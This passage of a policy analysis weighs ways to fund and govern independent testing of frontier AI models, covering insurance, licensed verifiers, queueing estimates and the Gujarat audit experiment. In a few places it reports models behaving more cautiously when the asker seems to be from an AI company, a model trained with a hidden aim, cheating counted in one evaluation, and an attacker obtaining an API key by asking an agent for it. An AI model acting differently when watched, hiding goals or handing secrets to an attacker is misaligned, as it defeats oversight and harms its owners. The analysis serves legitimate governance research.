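4. An insurer with many customers gains from safety measures that help all of them. LawAI's example is fire. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.
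5. The insurer therefore hires good assessors, charges risky developers more and may even pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

The fourth step is an advantage over direct contracts because it gives a private company a reason to pay for tests that benefit the whole industry. But the conclusion holds only for losses that an insurer can price and afford, which excludes catastrophic losses.

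Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The insurer would lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, while the expected harm is $500 million. A testing programme that cost $20 million and halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million and everyone else far more. The insurer would have no reason to pay for it, or to cut the premium by enough to persuade the developer to pay.

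Insurers also have little data on how often AI losses occur or how large they are, which is why CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents. Insurers have been writing AI exclusions into their policies. A developer can also choose its insurer, much as it can choose its verifier. An insurer that is too lenient about common accidents will soon lose money, but leniency about a once-in-a-century disaster could win it customers for decades before anyone noticed.

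Several proposals address the losses that private insurers cannot carry. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool for recurring losses below the catastrophic level, and federal reinsurance for catastrophic ones. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American reactor owners buy private cover and share the cost of an accident that exceeds it. A backstop helps victims, but it leaves insurers with no financial stake in the worst outcomes. The government would have to charge riskier developers more, and would need its own assessors to identify them.

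AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes turning to investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest on these bonds but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score in an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would work like a credit rating. Somebody would have to pay for the index, and if developers paid for their own scores, the original conflict of interest would return.

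Defenders of pooling can adopt the strongest part of the insurers' case by putting the pool's own money at risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) considers what would happen if the law made developers share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. They might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete and could buy cover elsewhere. Members of a mutual would want each other's tests to be strict because they might have to pay for the damage if another member's model failed, whereas a lax test of one developer costs the other members of an ordinary common fund nothing.

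The developers in a mutual insurer might not want the public to see test results, because a published warning about one member could help people who later sued the mutual. A handful of developers also could not cover a very large catastrophe between them. A mutual would improve the incentives inside a common fund, but a regulator would still have to see the results.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for business

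A common fund could become the only large buyer of tests. If it backed a poor method, most of the field would have to use it, and a tester that fell out with the fund would have few other customers. Some critics would therefore license several verifiers and let them compete. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In that proposal, the government would set safety goals and private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom argues that verifiers could improve their methods as the science advanced, and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice.

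The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed version. It would put an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing and create two levels of outside checking.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
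| What the outsider checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Also whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough |
| Who does the work | A competent third party | A licensed verifier |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Payment and conflict rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | The under secretary would write the rules |

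The bill does not specify how a developer should pay a licensed verifier. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of verifiers' funding. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. But according to King, each very large developer would choose its own verifier.

If six developers qualify and the under secretary licenses four verifiers, each verifier has one and a half clients on average, so at least one has a single client or none. A verifier with one client loses all its income from this work if that client leaves, so it is hard to see how it could be financially independent of the industry. A rule against paying for a favourable result does not help, because the developer can reward a lenient verifier by renewing its contract.

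King expects competition to encourage good work, since no developer would want a verifier that was known to be slow or incompetent, or that charged more. Competition of this kind would make verifiers fast and cheap, but it would give them much less reason to be strict. To keep them strict, the bill relies on the threat of losing their licence. The under secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking it if the models a verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

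The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to attract firms that a single lawsuit could bankrupt, but it removes the kind of financial stake that LawAI wants assessors to have.

The licensing office would also be weak. The LessWrong post points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, whereas the FRONTIER Act authorises no money for the new office. The office may charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. King notes that a developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent well over $10 billion before selling anything would not need a licensed verifier.

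The bill's access and reporting rules are much stronger than anything a voluntary fund could impose. A very large developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it refused. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

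Defenders of pooling could accept the licences and these powers and change only who hires the verifier. If a common fund assigned licensed verifiers to developers, the verifiers would still compete, but for the fund's approval. The under secretary's conflict rules could also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer, although with six developers in the market the cap could not be very low. Either change would improve the bill.

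Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the referral.

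If the bill passed, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits and verification of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. New York probably could not then add compulsory testing to its law and pay for it through its levy.

AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A California bill that would have offered developers protection from liability failed.

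### Direct contracts under strict conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman promised to embed evaluators at OpenAI, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms that would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Vinh Nguyen, and the heads of AVERI and FAR.AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) challenges the case for common funds indirectly, without rejecting them, because it implies that a developer can embed and even pay its own evaluators if the terms are right.

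The letter's first condition is that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. An ordinary fee is therefore acceptable. The rule against other business addresses the problem Arthur Andersen had with Enron. A tester that earned $400,000 for a test and $4 million for advising the same developer would clearly break it, but the letter does not define "significant".

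The other conditions cover how the evaluators work:

- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should have full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board. Developers may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue after they reach one.
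- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed the condition on editorial control because OpenAI had to approve the report. Payment through a common fund would not have changed that requirement.

The condition on retaliation is the hardest for a direct contract to meet, and it gives defenders of pooling their best reply. A developer could deposit three years' fees ($6 million, at $2 million a year) with an outside trustee, who would pay the tester regardless of its findings. The tester's fees would be safe for those three years, but it would know that the developer would then decide whether to renew the contract, a decision that someone else would make under a common fund.

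The letter's first condition also rules out some forms of pooling, because it forbids frontier developers from governing the tester. They would do so if SAFA ran its own tests and its three founders controlled its board. A fund that hired outside testers could meet the condition more easily.

The Forum has turned similar terms into a standard called AEF-1, and METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce are early adopters. A common fund could require every member to accept the standard. The main practical advantage of the direct approach is that developers can write the standard into their existing contracts now, without waiting for a fund or a new law.

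## Whether pooling produces more and faster testing

A strict contract can make a tester more independent, but it does not increase the number of testers. Supporters of a common fund also hope for more tests and shorter waits. Pooling could achieve both by spreading the cost of building tests, giving idle testers work, or providing testers with enough steady income to hire more staff.

### Building one test system instead of five

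If five developers each build their own test system, each might spend $10 million on the questions, the software that runs them and the secure computers. If they test ten models between them in a year, at $2 million a model, they pay 5 × $10 million + 10 × $2 million = $70 million in total. Sharing one system would reduce the total to $10 million + 10 × $2 million = $30 million.

The $40 million saving comes entirely from building four fewer systems, since each test costs as much as before. The money would buy 20 more tests, but a developer that sees testing as an expense may keep its share. If the shared system cost $20 million instead of $10 million because it had to work with five companies' software, the saving would fall to $30 million. Developers that already have their own systems would save nothing until those needed replacing.

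Tests quickly become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presents evidence that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests reveal little about them.

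Harder tests can be expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 40 would cost $2 million to $4 million. Five developers that each bought a set would pay $10 million to $20 million in total, and would probably bid up the price.

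Testers can share some of these costs without a fund. METR released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, as open-source software, and Hawk's intended users include at least one government unit. Testers cannot publish secret questions this way, so those questions are the best candidates for joint funding.

Even a shared testing system needs some work for each developer. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent also needs tools and a computer to work on, and a poor set-up can make a capable agent look weak.

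### Sharing testers who would otherwise be idle

A shared pool of testers can also shorten waits without anyone hiring more people. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is the standard way to estimate the effect.

In a hypothetical example, four developers each have one testing team. Models arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). A test takes two weeks on average, but the times vary widely, with many short tests and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). Each team tests models in order of arrival and is busy 80% of the time, so each developer submits about 21 models a year.

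For a single team, the mean wait before a test starts is:

wait = test time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 8 weeks

The wait is long because one slow test delays every test behind it, and a team with only 20% of its time to spare catches up slowly. Meanwhile, another developer's team may be idle.

Now put the four teams in one pool, where the next free team takes the next model. A new model has to wait only if all four teams are busy, which a standard result called the Erlang C formula puts at about 60% of the time. The mean wait becomes:

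wait = chance that all are busy × test time ÷ (number of teams × idle share) = 0.6 × 2 ÷ (4 × 0.2) = 1.5 weeks

The pool and the separate teams both complete about 83 tests a year, but the pool starts them sooner. If developers still accepted an eight-week wait, the pool could handle about 98 tests a year with the same staff. That 18% increase is useful but much less striking than the cut in waiting time.

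Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Arrangement | Mean wait before a test starts |
|---|---|
| One team for each developer | 8 weeks |
| Four interchangeable teams in a pool | 1.5 weeks |
| Pool of two biology and two cybersecurity teams, in equal demand | 3.6 weeks |
| Pool of four teams with four different specialities, in equal demand | 8 weeks |
| Four interchangeable teams in a pool, but each test takes 2.25 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
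| Five interchangeable teams in a pool | 0.3 weeks |
| Two teams for each developer, no pool | 0.4 weeks |

Pooling has no effect on the average wait when there are four different specialities, because a free biology team cannot take over a cybersecurity test. Real testers specialise. Future of Life Institute (2025) listed at least nine outside groups testing one company's models, including SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks, Apollo Research for deception, and METR for automated AI research and sabotage. Some of their work overlaps, so the effect of pooling them lies between the fully interchangeable and fully specialised cases.

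Teams also have to learn each developer's systems. If that adds a quarter of a week to each test, the pooled wait almost triples, to 4.4 weeks. If it adds half a week, the pool has no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit. Using the same access tools and contract terms across developers could therefore matter as much as pooling itself.

Clustered releases also reduce the gain from pooling. If all four developers submit two models on the same day and each test takes exactly two weeks, four models start at once and four wait two weeks, whether or not the teams are pooled, because no team is idle. METR published nine evaluation reports in 2025, six of them between 31 January and 16 April. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when developers asked for tests, but they suggest that requests cluster, as does the shared December deadline under the White House accord.

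Testing on a schedule would avoid some of this. METR designed its joint assessment of four developers so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when they released models. A second round followed between August and October 2026. A pool could give each developer a scheduled slot. This would suit models in internal use better than new releases, because developers decide when to release.

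Two weeks is also short for a serious examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a scheme in which even an audit at the lowest level of assurance takes a few weeks to a few months. Waits grow in proportion to test times, so with eight-week tests and the same 80% load, the pooled wait would be six weeks and the separate wait 32 weeks. At the third level of assurance, a lead auditor stays with one company for several years, so the team is never idle and has little time to share with other companies.

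### Income steady enough to hire on

A testing organisation that depends on individual contracts may earn $6 million in a good year and $2 million in a bad one. At about $450,000 per employee, it can safely keep four permanent staff. If it were guaranteed the same average income, $4 million a year, it could keep eight. Savings could cover the shortfall in bad years, but new organisations rarely have any.

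Steady money seems to help with recruitment. METR credits donors and strong interest from candidates for its hiring in the first half of 2026, when it recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes and moved some contractors into full-time jobs. It did this without a common fund. Long direct contracts could work as well, provided that a tester had several clients and did not depend on any one of them.

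Nor is a pool automatically steady. Unless its members commit for several years, all its testers suffer in the same bad year.

Hiring is the most valuable possible gain because it increases the amount of testing. The fifth team in the table cuts the pooled wait from 1.5 weeks to about two days and makes room for 26 more tests a year, but the consortium would have to find people to staff it.

### Money, people, access and computing power

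Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes someone at METR who calls the organisation "woefully under-resourced" and says it struggles to run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for. Only two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research looked into the break-in at Hugging Face for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

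Demand for testing is about to grow. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Six developers would together need 18 of these evaluations a year. If each evaluation occupied a biology team, a cybersecurity team and a loss-of-control team for eight weeks, the total would be 432 team-weeks, enough to keep about ten teams busy for 80% of the year. With five people in each team, that is about 50 specialists.

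Even a well-funded industry may struggle to reach 50. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved, and she reports that training more could take longer than many people realise. The teams may also need to be larger. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team. Krywko quotes him as saying that a missing role "can't be audited".

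Money can move people into testing. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, ten experts would cost a fund $10 million a year. But hiring them from other testers would not increase the total amount of testing, and hiring them from developers' own safety teams would reduce internal testing by as much as it increased outside testing. People already move from developers to outside testers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR.

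There might be more potential evaluators than the nonprofits usually listed. Curi points out that many other companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, thinks many existing evaluations leave out important measurements, such as how often a model introduces flaws into software. Firms like this know about security and have spare staff, though most have less experience of looking for deception in a frontier model. A fund that guaranteed several years of work would give them a reason to learn how.

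Testers also have too little access to models, but developers could fix this without spending much. Some testers told Axios that their time with a model before release had shrunk from weeks to days. A pool that cuts the wait from eight weeks to 1.5 helps little if the developer hands over the model five days before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows to the voluntary nature of developers' cooperation. A shared fund would not change that unless its members agreed to a minimum notice period.

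Pooled funding could solve only part of the computing power problem. It could pay for larger tests, which use more computing power and are sometimes too expensive to build. But testers also need access to the models, and they often have to share a single connection that caps their requests. If the cap is a million requests a day, four testers get 250,000 each, and hiring a fifth cuts each share to 200,000. Only the developer can raise the cap on a closed model.

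For the next year or so, expertise and access to models look like tighter limits than money. A fund that only spent more on tests in early 2027 would mostly bid for the same few people and then wait for access to the same models. The case for a fund is stronger over three or four years, because money can train testers and attract new firms. Rep. Sara Jacobs and Rep. Don Beyer seem to expect a similar delay. Jacobs told Irwin that the bill they are drafting would have the government do some of the testing while independent organisations build up their capacity.

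The number of models also matters. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about 17 a year for each company. Only 31 releases had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by launch, though the companies may have tested others privately. Most of the 857 were surely not frontier models. Still, no plausible pool could examine every release in depth, so somebody has to decide which new versions differ enough to need a full test.

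### The costs of sharing

A developer gains more from gaming a shared test suite than from gaming one that only it uses. It can do so without meaning to cheat, by running the suite on several versions of a model, fixing whatever fails and releasing the version with the best score. After a few rounds, the score may reflect tuning to the suite more than the model's underlying behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, warns that companies report results on alignment benchmarks although it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If five developers each use a different suite, the other four suites can expose a model that was tuned to one.

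Models can also change their behaviour according to who is asking. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI company, Krywko reports. The written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised someone. A single tester with a familiar style and set of tasks would be easier to recognise than several testers.

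Relying on one tester also means losing second opinions. Suppose a tester has a 70% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Two testers with independent methods have a 91% chance between them, since both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Two teams running the same suite have a chance much closer to 70%, because they tend to miss the same things. The flaw could then go unnoticed at every developer in the pool. Frontier Model Forum (2025) makes a similar case for outsiders who choose their own methods, separately from the case for outsiders who only add capacity. Shared judgements about scoring carry the same risk, because one choice would affect every developer's score. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

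A breakdown would affect every developer too. If a security breach closed the four-team pool for a month, 1.6 models a week would keep arriving and more than six would pile up. The pool can normally finish two a week, so it would reduce the backlog by only 0.4 models a week and need about 16 weeks to catch up. A separate team that closed for a month would take just as long to recover, but only one developer would have to wait.

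Breaches are a realistic worry. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outsiders attacked its systems. In March, someone stole a key to its account for publicly available models through an AI-written app that a researcher had put online. A flaw in the app had silently switched off its login protection. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the attacker got the key by asking an agent on the machine for it, then used up $600,000 of credits over three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits for free. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems; they tried and failed to reach internal data.

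METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, considers both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. But by then it had worked with the most capable internal models of four competing developers, so a successful attack on METR could have exposed all four. If each tester had a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, four separate testers with one developer each would have a 19% chance of at least one breach, but would almost never lose all four developers' secrets. One shared tester would have a 5% chance of losing all four developers' secrets. The expected number of developers exposed per year is 0.2 in both cases. A shared tester could afford better security, but it would also attract more determined attackers, and for secrets like these the added threat may well outweigh the better security.

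Some of the savings could go towards reducing these risks. If the five developers in the earlier example built two rival test systems, they would pay $40 million, which is $10 million more than for one system but $30 million less than for five. The extra $10 million looks well spent, because a fund could give the two systems to different testers, keep their questions separate and retire one set of questions if scores on it rose faster than scores on the other.

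### Whether developers act on the findings

More testing makes models safer only if developers act on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers do. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

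The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

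The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates the share of warnings that companies ignored, because it would also count cases where a developer fixed the problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the tester. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to do both. Nobody can tell from public records how large the overstatement is, so those who pay for the tests cannot tell whether their money made a difference.

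If the documented rate held, 50 more significant findings from a common fund would lead to about seven public fixes. Better follow-up might achieve more than extra tests. Belfer Center researchers compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and verification could make companies respond more consistently. A common fund could write some of these procedures into its membership terms. Each developer would have to answer every significant finding in writing by a fixed date, and the fund would pay the tester to check the repair.

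## Whether a common fund weakens developers' influence over testers

A tester may soften a report even if the developer never asks it to, because the developer will later make decisions that affect the tester, such as whether to renew its contract or give it access to the next model. A common fund would take some of those decisions away from individual developers.

### Seven channels of influence

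The table assumes that the fund has its own staff and that they choose the testers.

| Channel | What one developer can do under a direct contract | What a common fund changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tester | Pick one it expects to be lenient | One developer can no longer choose; the developers together still can if they control the board |
| Renewing the contract | Drop a tester after a harsh report | One developer can no longer do this, but the fund can drop the tester for everyone |
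| Setting the budget | Pay only for a shallow test | The developers together decide how much to contribute |
| Granting access | Offer too little, or offer it too late | Nothing, unless members accept access terms in advance |
| Shaping the tests | Negotiate a narrow scope | The fund sets the scope, though developers may advise it and still supply much of the information |
| Controlling publication | Insist on approving the report | Nothing, unless members accept publication terms in advance |
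| Offering later jobs | Hire the tester's staff | Nothing |

A common fund makes a tester less dependent on any one developer but more dependent on the fund's board. Suppose a tester earns $4 million a year, half of it from Developer A. Under a direct contract, A could respond to a harsh report by not renewing, and the tester would lose half its income. Now suppose A and four rivals each pay $2 million into a common fund, which pays the tester the same $4 million. If A leaves over the report, the fund shrinks by a fifth, and cutting every tester's pay by the same percentage would take $800,000 from this one, or 20% of its income. But if the fund's board drops the tester, the tester loses the whole $4 million. Under direct contracts, that would happen only if all its clients left.

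A tester paid by a fund therefore has less to fear from one developer and more from several acting together. The other four developers have little reason to punish a harsh report on A, since A is their competitor. They are more likely to unite against a tester that wants longer testing before every release or finds the same flaw in all their models. Drug companies have the same kind of collective influence over the FDA's deadlines.

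Independent board members can limit this collective influence, as the public governors who hold half the seats on FINRA's board are meant to do, but they cannot make developers contribute. Unequal contributions also give the largest contributor more leverage than the others. If developers paid in proportion to their 2026 capital spending plans, Amazon would provide about 30% of the money from the four largest spenders.

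### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors from a central pool comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports.

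Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. For what plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the usual one. The reform had four parts:

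1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

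Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
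| How far auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other group. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour, because a difference within the same firms can't be explained by the reform attracting more honest ones.

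Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in that group. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few very dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues, citing those plants' poor records, argue that the extreme readings were genuine.

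The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. That fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Why the pool cannot take the credit

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They doubt that some parts would have worked alone. If a pool had paid a flat fee but plants had still chosen their auditors, the plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid too little, they would have been unable to afford the measurements. A higher fee without repeat measurements might only have given auditors more money for the same false reports.

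Some evidence also supports two of the other parts. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at plants in the usual system after a college had checked their work there. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result, but they suggest that checking auditors' work matters as well as changing who pays them.

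The pool also differed from the proposed AI funds because the researchers raised the money themselves. The plants had no contributions to withhold and no board seats. The Gujarat case therefore shows what can happen when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit, but not whether a pool financed by those companies would make them as independent.

### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful lesson for an AI fund may be to set aside money for repeating some of its tests. If a fund commissioned 20 tests a year at $2 million each, repeating a fifth of them would cost another $8 million a year. The deterrent would be weaker than in Gujarat because each tester would do so few tests. A tester that did four a year, each with a 20% chance of being repeated, would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of having none repeated that year.

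Repeat tests are also harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys. Two engineers with the same equipment should measure roughly the same amount of soot, but METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, so a second tester could reach a very different result without either being biased. A bonus for agreeing with the second tester might encourage both to use the same conventional method, and the fund would lose the benefit of independent opinions. It would be safer to repeat only the mechanical parts of a test, such as running the same questions on the same version of a model, and have another expert review the judgements.

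Another way to check testers would be to plant a flaw and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something the monitor should notice. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A fund could mix such models with real ones, so that testers who left out an awkward finding would risk being caught. The fund would need a developer's help to make convincing copies, and it would have to judge testers only on flaws they could have found with their access.

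The small number of developers and testers is a further difficulty. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms for its 473 plants, whereas a fund for frontier models might have six developers and three or four testers for each kind of risk. They would all know one another, and the same developers and testers would be paired repeatedly. Testers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such settings should last longer than a year. This would save work but give the developer longer to win the tester over.

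Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, but there is no sign that the main AI testers do. The known problems with AI testers are milder, such as METR leaving some unflattering claims out of a report on four developers. A fund would have less dishonesty to remove, so it is unlikely to cut false reports by 80%.

Gujarat's regulator could shut down polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or water to one plant in ten. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report, and the reform did not clearly change that. An AI fund without legal powers would have even more trouble making an unwilling developer take part or act on the results.

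### Credit ratings

Companies that borrow money by selling bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay it. Until the 1970s, investors paid for these ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used these changes as a natural experiment.

When only Moody's charged borrowers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them, its ratings rose and the gap closed. Its ratings rose for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from being generous. This comparison isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, because the rules for assigning and checking raters were not reformed at the same time.

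Duflo and colleagues summarise two more studies that point the same way. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades.

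But in a 2003 study of corporate bonds, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of the Federal Reserve found no sign that rating agencies protected their income by being slower to downgrade the borrowers that brought them the most business. Covitz and Harrison concluded that agencies cared more about their reputation with investors.

These results are easier to reconcile if reputation works best where outsiders can check a rating. Thousands of investors follow large companies and will notice if an agency is slow to react to bad news. Far fewer could check a rating of a complicated bundle of loans. Frontier AI testing looks more like rating the loans, since outsiders cannot see most of the evidence and may wait years to learn whether a reassuring report was right.

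The United States nearly tried neutral assignment for ratings. In 2010, the Senate voted to create a board that would have assigned rating agencies to some of these complex securities. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

### Financial audits

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors almost everywhere, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In a 2000 study of British companies, Clive Lennox estimated that they would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditor. This suggests that some companies got better opinions by choosing when to keep or replace their auditor.

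Studies of fee size have found less evidence of influence. Mark DeFond and two colleagues examined 1,158 American companies in financial distress and found no link between auditors' fees and their likelihood of warning that a client might fail. This was true of both audit fees and fees for consulting and other services. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in 2001 that local offices of the five largest audit firms were, if anything, stricter with the clients that contributed most to the office's income.

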